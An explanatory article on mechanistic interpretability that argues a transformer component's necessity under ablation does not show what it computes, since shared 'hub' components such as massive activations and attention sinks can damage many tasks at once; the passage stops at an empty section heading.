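# The hub hypothesis: why the necessity of a residual-stream component does not show what it computes

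## The residual stream and what an ablation measures

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, based on the numbers inside it as it runs. In a standard experiment called ablation, researchers disable part of a language model and see which behaviours get worse. When a behaviour fails, they often conclude that the disabled part computes it. The rival explanation, the hub hypothesis, is that many different computations use that part, so disabling it would damage almost anything the model does. To choose between these explanations, we need to know exactly what researchers remove in an ablation and what they measure afterwards. Both depend on the structure of the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

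### How a transformer builds its answer

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A transformer does this by keeping a vector for each token position, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model learned in training. Each layer then computes further vectors and adds them to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which all the layers communicate, and which does no processing of its own.

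Attention heads and MLP blocks do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. For the position it is updating, it computes a weight for that position and for each earlier one, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, the block's neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result back down to the width of the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole update as a sum:

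stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the layer's heads + output of its MLP block

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that does little more than reweight the terms for any fixed input. Applied at every layer, the formula gives a final vector equal to the embedding plus everything that every head and block has added. A fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns this vector into one score (a logit) per vocabulary token, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, while at the final layer a single matrix multiplication is enough to read off the prediction.

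Because the residual stream is a sum, removing one term changes the answer in more than one way. The term is missing from the last vector, which shifts the scores directly. Every later head and block also receives a stream without the term, so their outputs shift too, and an ablation measures the total of the direct and indirect effects.

Some recent models have several parallel residual streams instead of one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models with hyper-connections, which widen the residual stream by a fixed factor and mix the resulting streams between layers. Ablation works in much the same way on such models. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) sets whole streams to zero, two at a time, and measures how much the predicted token probabilities change.

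### Components and directions

A component is anything a researcher can remove from the residual stream. The simplest examples are the output of one attention head and the output of one MLP block. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 234 of these in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B. A researcher can also remove single neurons, and the models in that study have between 229,376 and 350,208 of them.

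Other components are not confined to one head or block. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate it and every matrix that interacts with it without changing the model's behavior. A meaningful quantity therefore need not correspond to a single entry of the vector, so researchers look for it along a direction, or axis, specified by a unit vector v. The dot product h·v gives the position of a stream vector h along that axis. Several directions at right angles to one another span a subspace, which can also be a component.

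A common way to find a direction is to average the stream vectors for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did this in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, using positive and negative adjectives in invented film reviews, and then tried four other methods on the same data. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five resulting directions had cosine similarities with one another between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular ones). None had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction.

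### What goes in the component's place

Later layers need some input, so disabling a component means replacing its output with another value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt chosen at random. Zero and mean ablation can give different results for the same component.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt the model. Deletion removes the information the output held about the prompt. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value misleads the later layers. They may process the prompt as though it were a different one, or produce nonsense because they receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the component's information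 matters.

They proposed replacing the component with the constant that minimises the expected gap between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's. In practice, they start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it holds no information about any of them, and deletion is as complete as under zero ablation. No other method that ignores the prompt can achieve a smaller expected gap, because it must either use one constant or draw constants at random, and the average over random draws cannot beat the best single constant.

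Li and Janson measured how much of the damage from the usual ablation methods is spoofing. They used a much-studied task, indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median head or block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. On their reasoning the excess is all spoofing, so spoofing makes up close to nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation for a typical component on this task. Zero ablation, which needs no reference data or optimisation, is still common.

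### Removing a direction

To ablate a direction, a researcher subtracts from the stream vector the part that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose the stream has only two entries, the stream vector is h = (2, 1), and v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Then h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the part of h along v is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is zero. The subtraction reduces the squared length of the stream vector from 5 to 1.

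Now suppose another prompt produces h = (5, 5). Its position along v is 7 instead of 2, but the same subtraction again gives (0.8, −0.6). The two vectors differed only along v, so after the ablation later layers receive the same vector for both prompts. The ablation leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Mean ablation moves every vector to the average position along v instead of to zero. For these two prompts the average is 4.5, and both vectors become (3.5, 3). To ablate a subspace, the researcher subtracts the part along each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it.

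A researcher must also choose the layers and token positions at which to apply the formula. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) applies it at one layer, taking v from a probe, a simple classifier that reads some variable off the stream. After a subtraction at only one layer, later layers can write the missing part back in, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) subtracts one direction at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Tigges and colleagues ablated their sentiment direction at every token position and then, separately, at commas alone, because they had found that the model collects a clause's sentiment at its punctuation.

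### Necessity and sufficiency as numbers

Barez and colleagues state a strict condition for necessity, under which removing the component makes the behaviour disappear. Experiments instead measure necessity by degree. Researchers choose a measure of performance and subtract the ablated model's score from the intact model's. They treat a large difference as evidence that the component is necessary.

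Researchers often measure an ablation's effect by the change in accuracy. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction, classification of real film reviews lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing the direction only at commas reduced above-chance accuracy by 36%. (If a model had classified every review correctly and chance was 50%, a 76% loss would leave it 62% correct.) Li and Subramani define necessity relative to a random ablation, on the grounds that a network loses some capacity when any set of components is removed. They separately ablate the components of interest and a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and blocks, then divide the difference between the two resulting accuracies by the intact model's accuracy. If accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 80% without the random set and 35% without the chosen one, necessity is 45/90, or 0.5.

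Log-probability is a finer measure because it falls whenever the right answer becomes less likely, even if that answer remains the model's top choice. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, zeroed five attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while the model added and subtracted clock times. The log-probability of the correct answer fell by 1.875 nats (units of the natural logarithm), equivalent to dividing its probability by about 6.5.

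Sufficiency, the converse of necessity, means that the behaviour occurs when only the component is active. To test it, a researcher can ablate everything outside the component and measure how much performance remains. For a direction, the usual test is to add it to the stream and see whether the behaviour appears. Jalal-Kamali did this alongside the removal. The behaviour was Llama's tendency to answer some requests, such as one for a message with an unkind premise, with a clarifying question. On 50 test prompts, the rate was 40% with nothing added. Adding a multiple of the direction about as long as a typical stream vector at that layer raised the rate to 86%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. Removing the direction cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 in 50 to 9, and on a second set of 50 prompts from 23 to 5. Jalal-Kamali reads the additions as showing that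 the direction is sufficient, and uses the removal to test whether it is necessary.

### Circuits and how researchers find them

Few behaviours depend on one head or block alone. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers think produce a behaviour. The standard small example comes from Elhage and colleagues, who studied transformers with two layers and no MLP blocks. Given the sequence A B C A B, such a model predicts C using two heads, neither of which could do this alone. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the final B, a head in the second layer finds that position and copies its token, C.

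In larger models, researchers search for circuits by activation patching. They prepare a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted one that differs as little as possible but calls for another answer, such as the sentence about Mary and John with different names. They run the model on both, insert one component's output from the corrupted run into the clean run, and record how far the right answer's score drops relative to a wrong answer's. This is a kind of ablation in which the replacement value comes from a matched prompt. Researchers include in the circuit the components whose replacement causes the largest drop. They can also patch single connections this way and discard those that make no difference.

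Patching takes a separate run of the model for every component, which is bearable for a few hundred heads and blocks but not for 300,000 neurons across a thousand prompts. Researchers therefore estimate the result with calculus. For each component they multiply the difference between its clean and corrupted outputs by the gradient of the performance measure, which is the rate at which the measure changes as that output changes:

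estimated effect ≈ gradient × (clean output − corrupted output)

Two forward runs and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. The estimate is exact only if the measure responds linearly, so one refinement averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. Another variant, relevance patching, replaces the gradient with a signal that follows different rules as it passes back through the layers. Li and Subramani ran both on the same prompts and found only a weak correlation between the two sets of scores, 0.36 on average. In their survey of methods, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe gradient scores as a quick ranking step before proper interventions.

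Scores for single prompts have to be combined to identify a circuit for a task. In their main analysis, Li and Subramani keep the top-scoring 10% of components for each of 1,000 prompts, and include in the task's circuit those kept on at least half of the prompts. They then ablate the circuit to check that it matters. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and are seldom small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

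### From damage to function

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses these measurements to look for neurons in the late MLP blocks that matter for arithmetic whether a problem is written in symbols, code or words. When every other neuron in those blocks is held at its average, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer recover nearly the full model's performance on addition and subtraction. The study tests necessity by knocking out the shared neurons. It concludes that they are "both causally necessary and sufficient for arithmetic computation" within those blocks.

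The wording moves from what happens to the answers to what the neurons are for, and other work routinely takes the same step. Jiang, who disputes the practice, reports that researchers take a large fall in accuracy after an ablation as evidence that the computation depends on the direction they removed. Quirke writes that studies often assign a component a role when removing it damages a behaviour, its output encodes information about the task, and restoring that output repairs the damage. The glossary of *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) builds the step into its definition of a circuit as the path through the components that "compute some behavior". The general inference is that because the behaviour fails without the component, the component computes the behaviour.

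## The hub hypothesis and the argument from shared use

If a component matters to one task merely because it matters to all of them, we cannot infer its function from its necessity. As Li and Subramani point out, its importance then reveals little about how the model performs that task. The hub hypothesis is that a particular component matters for this reason, and the competing hypothesis is that the component is a specialised mechanism.

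### What each explanation predicts

A specialised mechanism is a component that carries out one computation and matters only to behaviours that use that computation. A hub is a component that many different computations depend on. A researcher can test for the difference by ablating a component and measuring the damage on a wide range of tasks. If the component is specialised, performance should drop on the tasks that use its computation and barely change on the rest. If it is a hub, performance should drop on most tasks, including tasks unrelated to the one the researcher first studied.

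The phrase "use that computation" matters because a component that adds numbers might serve sums, dates and restaurant bills, and worse performance on all of these would not be evidence that it is a hub. The prediction can be tested only on control tasks, which should not need the computation if the claim about the component is right. A component might also fall between the two definitions by serving only four or five unrelated computations, and neither term would describe it well.

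*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports both patterns after ablating groups of features that activate together. Removing the groups for facts about countries left accuracy at or near 100% in most cases, even on other facts about countries. Removing the groups for transforming verbs lowered accuracy on every task, to as low as 62 to 73%.

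Neuropsychologists face the same choice when a patient with a small brain lesion fails several kinds of test. Hwang, Shine and colleagues (2021), in *Neuropsychological evidence of multi-domain network hubs in the human thalamus*, set out two competing predictions for the thalamus, a deep brain structure connected to many parts of the cortex. If each mental ability has its own circuit between thalamus and cortex, lesions that impair different abilities should lie in different places, but if the thalamus contains hubs, those lesions should overlap. Of 20 patients with damage only to the thalamus, 12 had marked impairments in more than two areas of ability, and their lesions overlapped at a site on the left side. The other eight were impaired on at most one test, and their lesions did not share that site.

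Deficits might be broad only because they are severe, so the researchers compared these 12 patients with 145 others who had similar average impairment from lesions elsewhere. Eleven of the 12 were impaired on more tests than that comparison predicted, and lesion size did not explain the difference. The researchers also used brain scans of healthy people to measure how widely each part of the thalamus connects to the cortex, and found wider connections where lesions had caused broad deficits. This gave them evidence of a hub from a source other than the damage. In a transformer, the equivalent would be to show that many later heads and blocks read a component's output, and then to check whether ablating the component does broad damage.

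### The argument, premise by premise

The case against reading function off necessity has five steps:

1. Ablating a hub damages most behaviours.
2. The target task is one of those behaviours.
3. So if the component is a hub, ablating it should damage the target task.
4. If the component is a mechanism specialised for the target task, ablating it should also damage the target task.
5. So damage to the target task cannot show which of the two the component is.

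This conclusion applies only to experiments that measure the target task alone, and it leaves open whether any given component is a hub.

Whether ablating a hub damages most behaviours depends on how the researcher ablates it, even though it sounds true by definition that it would. Later layers can partly rebuild what the researcher removed, which would make a real hub look less important than it is. The choice of replacement value sometimes determines whether there is any damage. The result also depends on which behaviours the researcher tests. A component that every arithmetic and coding task depends on would look like a hub if the researcher tested only those tasks, but much less like one if the tests were mainly translation and film reviews.

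Removing a hub is likely to damage the target task, though in principle it might not. Researchers select components by how much the target task suffers without them, so any hub the task depends on will rank high. This selection guarantees damage to the target task, whatever kind of component is responsible. Testing on fresh prompts does little to change this, because the ranking is usually stable. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found a rank correlation of 0.974 between the effects on one half of the prompts and the effects on the other.

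The most doubtful step is the assumption that ablating a specialised mechanism damages its task, since the model might have a backup that takes over. But if backups are more common for specialised mechanisms than for hubs, damage to the target task is mild evidence for a hub rather than a specialised mechanism. The amount of damage would distinguish the two only if ablating a hub and ablating a specialised mechanism typically damaged the target task by different amounts, and nothing in the definitions implies that they do.

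### What necessity does establish

Necessity still shows that the component is relevant to the behaviour under that intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a formal theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a neural network. It represents an ablation with three variables: the input, the output and a switch. Turning the switch on changes the output from what the network would normally produce to the degraded behaviour. No variable stands for the information in the ablated part, so the model can represent that the network uses a concept but not how. If researchers measure only the target task, the same three-variable model fits a hub and a specialised mechanism equally well.

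The same work sets a stricter standard for experiments that try to erase one concept from a network. The ablation must degrade the chosen behaviour and leave other behaviours unchanged, so ablating a hub would fail.

The qualification "under that intervention" also matters because an ablation can alter something other than the intended component. Huang found existing code that was meant to zero one attention head but instead zeroed a slice of the attention block's output, after the block had mixed its heads together. On GPT-2 small, the effects this code measured for individual heads were almost uncorrelated with those from a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods' top five heads had none in common.

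With the ablation corrected, Huang looked for heads that help GPT-2 small continue a repeated sequence of four words. The five heads that mattered most on half of the prompts also mattered on the other half, where zeroing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads had as large an effect. This is good evidence that the five heads are necessary for copying. Huang then measured the same heads' effect on simple addition. The effect on copying was only 0.139 nats larger, so zeroing one of these heads reduced performance on addition by about 0.27 nats on average, roughly two thirds of the reduction on copying.

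Random heads produced a difference at least that large 7.8% of the time. In a larger run that Huang had committed to beforehand, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and random heads matched it 27% of the time. The evidence that these heads matter was solid, but the evidence that they matter to copying in particular weakened with more data. (In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the selected heads did pass the test for specificity.) Huang ranks causal claims in three levels, from an intervention effect to a specific causal contribution to a mechanistic role, and places the GPT-2 result at the lowest. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where nearly all later processing can read their output. One might expect to find hubs there, but Huang's experiment does not show that these heads are hubs.

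### A toy network with a shared gain

A very small network shows how a component can be necessary for a task while holding no information about it. Suppose the network answers yes-or-no questions of two kinds, task A and task B. One part of it computes a, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no on task A, and another part computes b in the same way for task B. A third component, g, multiplies both:

output for A = g·a

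output for B = g·b

A positive output means yes, a negative one means no, and at zero the network picks an answer at random. If g equals 1 on every prompt, the network gets every question right.

Setting g to zero makes both outputs zero and reduces accuracy on each task from 100% to 50%. By the usual standard, g is necessary for task A, and someone who tested only task A might conclude that g computes the answer. But g has the same value for every question, so it carries no information about either task. Only a and b distinguish yes from no. Setting g to its mean, which is 1, changes nothing. In Li and Janson's terms, all the damage from zeroing g is spoofing, because there was no information to delete. Large models contain something similar. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a few very large values in the stream that barely change between inputs but ruin the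 model's predictions when set to zero.

Now suppose g varies. It is −1 on questions that contain the word "not", which reverses the right answer, and 1 on the rest. The parts that compute a and b ignore the word, so the network needs g to get the reversed questions right. If a fifth of the questions in each task contain "not", the mean of g is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Fixing g at 0.6 removes the information about which questions are reversed. The network then gets every ordinary question right and every reversed one wrong, so accuracy on both tasks falls by 20 points to 80%.

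In another version, only task A has questions with "not", and they make up half of its prompts. On task B, g is always 1. With equal numbers of prompts from the two tasks, the mean of g is 0.5. Setting g to 0.5 leaves accuracy perfect on task B but reduces it to chance on task A, because g no longer marks which answers the network should reverse.

| How g behaves | A and B after setting g to zero | A after setting g to its mean | B after setting g to its mean |
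|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| −1 on a fifth of the questions in both tasks | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| −1 on half of task A's questions, 1 on all of task B's | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Zero ablation gives the same result for all three networks, although g does something different in each. In the last network, g looks like a hub under zero ablation and like a mechanism specialised for task A under mean ablation. Both descriptions are partly right, because task B needs g to be positive but only task A needs it to vary. Researchers who call a component a hub should therefore state which ablation they used.

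Neuroscientists have names for these kinds of dependence. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) call a brain region instructive if it provides information that a task uses, and permissive if the animal needs it only because it keeps another region at a working level of activity, much as the constant g does. The distinction comes from work on songbirds. Switching off a forebrain region disrupted their song, but the song recovered once a downstream region adjusted its own activity.

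Since a brief inactivation does damage in both cases, Quintana and colleagues designed an experiment with further stages and ran it on the primary visual cortex of mice. Silencing this region on a third of trials made the mice much worse at detecting faint patterns. When the researchers kept it silent throughout every session, performance had largely recovered by the first full day. They then silenced it on only a third of trials again, and the deficit returned. If the visual cortex were merely permissive, the region that depended on it should have adjusted by then, and the deficit should not have returned. The researchers conclude that the visual cortex is instructive, and that the mice relied on other circuits while it was silent.

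A language model with fixed weights cannot adjust between runs in this way. Setting a component to its mean is the closest substitute, because it restores the usual level of activity without restoring the information. But it does not distinguish a hub from a specialised mechanism. When both tasks contain reversed questions, g is instructive and shared.

### What other tasks add

To choose between the explanations, a researcher has to measure something on which they disagree. The invented figures below show the points of accuracy that three unrelated tasks lose when a researcher ablates one component or another:

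| Ablated component | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 48 | 53 |
| Q | 50 | 1 | 2 |

Someone who tested only task A would report the same finding for P and Q. The columns for tasks B and C suggest that P is a hub and that Q does something specific to task A.

Ablating Quirke's five clock-arithmetic heads also reduced performance on other families of prompts by up to 0.486 nats, about a quarter of the damage to clock arithmetic. Quirke found cleanly selective sets of heads in 13 of 18 combinations of model and prompt family. But he had ranked heads by how selective they were, so the count shows that selective heads often exist, not that a typical important head is selective.

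A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. Suppose, for illustration, that the ablation has a 0.9 chance of damaging task A whether the component is specialised for A or is a hub. The ratio for damage to A is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so someone who thought a hub four times as likely as a specialised component before the experiment should still think so afterwards.

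Suppose the researcher also tests task B. If the component is specialised, the chance that performance falls on A but not B is 0.8, and the chance that it falls on both is 0.1. If the component is a hub, those chances are 0.05 and 0.85. If performance falls only on A, the likelihood ratio for specialisation is 0.8/0.05 = 16, and odds of four to one against specialisation become four to one in favour. If it falls on both, the ratio is 0.1/0.85, or about 0.12, and the odds against specialisation rise to 34 to one.

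The ratio of 16 depends heavily on the assumption that ablating a hub would rarely leave performance on task B intact. If task B is so easy that the model usually manages it even when badly damaged, the chance of this might be 0.4, and the ratio drops to 2. A control task that the model already fails is even less informative. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy on them. If accuracy were the measure, "A falls and B does not" would be as likely for a hub as for a specialised mechanism, and the ratio would go back to 1. Huang avoided this by measuring log-probability, which can still fall when accuracy is zero.

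### Other meanings of "hub"

Several related ideas use the word "hub" or describe something that causes the same damage. The best known is the semantic hub hypothesis, from Wu, Yu and colleagues' *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2025). It holds that a language model's middle layers represent inputs with similar meanings in similar ways, whether the inputs are English, Chinese, code, images or sound. The name comes from a theory of the brain in which a central hub combines information from "spokes", regions that each handle one sense.

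Wu and colleagues compared a model's internal vectors for 5,260 English sentences with those for their Chinese translations. In the middle layers, the vectors for a sentence and its translation were clearly more similar than those for mismatched sentences. They also applied the unembedding matrix to earlier layers to see which token each vector was closest to. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its vectors from layer 17 until near the end were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese one. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the pattern reversed.

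They then changed the vectors to see whether the output changed to match. In one experiment, they replaced a model's vectors for a patch of colour in an image with vectors built from English colour words. In the best layers, more than 80% of the time, the model named the new colour and still correctly named a second colour they had not changed. Steering the sentiment of text across languages worked less well. Adding a vector made from "Good" and "Bad" raised the average sentiment of Spanish text from 0.143 to 0.159, a change smaller than the variation between runs, and hardly affected Chinese text.

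The semantic hub hypothesis concerns what the stream represents, while the hub hypothesis concerns how much depends on one component. Either could be true without the other. A model could represent meaning in the same way for every language and still spread it over thousands of directions, each important to only a few tasks. Conversely, the constant g is a hub that represents nothing. Multilingual models also keep some information specific to each language, as *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) notes; it proposes that only the more abstract levels are shared. Ablation can connect the two subjects, representation and dependence. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses it to test whether the components that make a model's activity resemble a human reader's brain activity are common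 to all languages or specific to one.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "causal hub" to mean the layer, or short run of layers, where removing a certain direction does the most damage to spatial reasoning beyond any damage to symbolic logic. This was layer 5 in one model and layer 27 in another. A causal hub in this sense is where an ablation is most selective, which is close to the opposite of what "hub" means in the hub hypothesis.

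The hardest case to tell apart is a component that packs unrelated features together. Suppose one MLP block writes two numbers to the stream along different directions, and task A uses one while task B uses the other. Ablating the block damages both tasks, as ablating g does, so the block as a whole counts as a hub. But the tasks share no quantity inside it. Removing either direction alone damages only the task that uses it. The constant g cannot be divided this way, because both tasks depend on the same number.

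## Why removing one component can damage many behaviours

Ablating one component can damage many tasks because they all use it, or because the ablation disturbs the model in ways that may have little to do with what the component normally contributes. The component is a hub only if the tasks share it. Each possible cause leaves different evidence, which a researcher can look for.

### Early processing that later layers share

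If an early component does something that later layers need for almost any text, such as combining the tokens that make up a word, removing it may damage translation, arithmetic and film reviews. But a component's early position proves little by itself, because later layers may not use most of the information available to them.

A researcher can find out which later parts of a model use a component by withholding its output from only some of them. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) call this a path cut in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They remove the output of certain heads from the input of selected later heads, while every other part of the model still receives it. If cutting the path to one group of later heads damages task A, and cutting the path to another group damages task B, then the model uses the component for both tasks, through different later heads. If all the damage passes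 through one later head instead, that head is the better candidate for the hub.

### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights on the tokens must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant to the head. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) traces the sink to the first two layers, which give the first token's vector a very large norm and a fixed direction. Heads throughout the network use this vector as a reference point.

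*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) zeroed the first token's value vector, which holds what a head copies from that position, in every head of two models. Performance barely changed, so the sink seems to absorb spare attention weight rather than supply information.

When an ablation reduces attention to the first token, the spare attention weight moves to other tokens. Heads that would have added almost nothing may then copy irrelevant material into the stream, on every kind of prompt. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes something like this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose MLP blocks consist of many separate "experts". Removing certain experts made the attention sink disappear, and the study proposes that this is why performance deteriorated.

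A researcher can check for this cause by comparing attention weights before and after the ablation. If heads in many layers stop attending to the first token on both target and control prompts, the loss of the sink is a likely cause of the damage. The evidence would be stronger if restoring only the first token's vector repaired most of the damage.

### Massive activations and the super weight

The first token's vector is long because a few of its entries are very large. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that the largest values in LLaMA2-7B are around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. These large values always occupy the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear after layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Setting four of them to zero at layer 2 reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95%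 to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized values did not reduce accuracy.

These values are not equally important in every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many others. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. These are some of their results on Wikipedia text:

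| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how massive activations produce attention sinks. One or two early blocks write huge values into a few entries of a token's vector, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by writing similar values with the opposite sign. In between, every block first divides its input vector by the vector's length. At a token with massive activations, nearly all the length comes from those few entries, so the division shrinks the other entries almost to zero. The attention heads therefore receive nearly the same vector from such tokens whatever the prompt, and a head can learn to put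 its spare attention weight on them.

The first token reliably produces massive activations because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Its attention output is therefore the same linear function of its own vector in every prompt. In the seven models Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a large value in one entry of the input to an early MLP block triggers massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is entry 894. At the first token of one random sequence it was about 8.8, while every other entry was below 2 in absolute value. When they fed the block random vectors, it produced massive activations if the largest number was in entry 894, but not if it was in either of two other entries they tried. They found such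 an entry in all six models they examined. They also corrected the earlier explanation's assumption that the block's nonlinear function leaves its input almost unchanged, which was approximately true in only one of the six.

This dependence can trace back to a single weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing one parameter could raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to guessing. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in five models, which greatly increased perplexity in all of them. In five other models, they removed weights chosen by size alone, with no measurable effect. A super weight therefore matters because of the activation it produces, not just because it is large. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions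 produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 text samples tested.

Their results for OLMo-7B also show that a control task can fail to reveal such a collapse. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, yet accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model could no longer predict ordinary text, but it could still often rank the right answer above three wrong ones. Someone who used only those questions as a control might have thought the damage was modest.

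All these tasks need the massive activations, so whatever produces them is a hub. But the tasks need them only as a constant, as in the toy network with a shared gain, and this need comes from how the model learned rather than from the tasks. Sun and colleagues trained 7B models with different designs to see which features were essential. One design with extra normalisation reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92. Its perplexity was 10.0, compared with 10.1 for the standard model, so a model can evidently predict text just as well without massive activations.

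Researchers can recognise this cause when zeroing a component ruins every task but setting it to its mean changes nothing. They can confirm it by checking that the component's value barely varies between prompts.

### Values the model never met in training

Removing a component can give later layers unfamiliar values, which cause some of what Li and Janson call spoofing. These values can hurt performance on any task, including tasks that do not use the component's information.

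An experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows how much an ablation's result can depend on the replacement value. A researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the stream at layer 12. This small network rewrites each stream vector as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. Zeroing head 3 in that layer cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that head 3 drives it. But when the researcher set the head to its mean output instead, the activity rose by 7%. Mean ablation of any single head in the layer changed the feature's activity by at most about 14%.

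The feature seems to need something close to head 3's usual output, but not its variation from prompt to prompt. This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one model and one layer, the prompts were artificial, and the exact percentages come from one run. Ablating head 6, by contrast, reduced another feature by about 30% under both methods. The result for head 3 also leaves open whether other heads supply the same information and can compensate when head 3 is ablated.

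Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to calculate how far a replacement value is from anything normal. They study neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true, and pair each statement with a twin that has the opposite answer. They then put every possible value of the neuron on a scale. On this scale, +1 is its normal value for the statement, −1 is its value for the twin, and 0 is halfway between:

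dose = 2 × (midpoint − inserted value) / (value for the twin − value for the statement)

Suppose a neuron's value is 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false twin, so the midpoint is 5. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × 5 / (4 − 6) = −5, which puts the neuron five times as far from the midpoint towards "false" as a real false statement would. On the false twin, the dose is 2 × 5 / (6 − 4) = +5, which makes the statement look even more false. Removing the information would instead correspond to a dose of 0. Setting the neuron to 5 would achieve this for this pair, but other pairs have different midpoints, so mean ablation gives each of them a different dose.

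The most direct test for this cause is to compare the damage from different replacement values. If control tasks suffer large damage under zero ablation but little under mean or optimal ablation, they do not depend on the component's information. They might still depend on its constant level, as with massive activations.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares each ablation in a vision model with a disturbance of the same size, at the same place, that is unrelated to what the block computed. One version keeps the size of the change in every entry but flips the signs. If the unrelated disturbance does as much damage as the ablation, the ablation gives no evidence about what the component does.

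### Lost capacity

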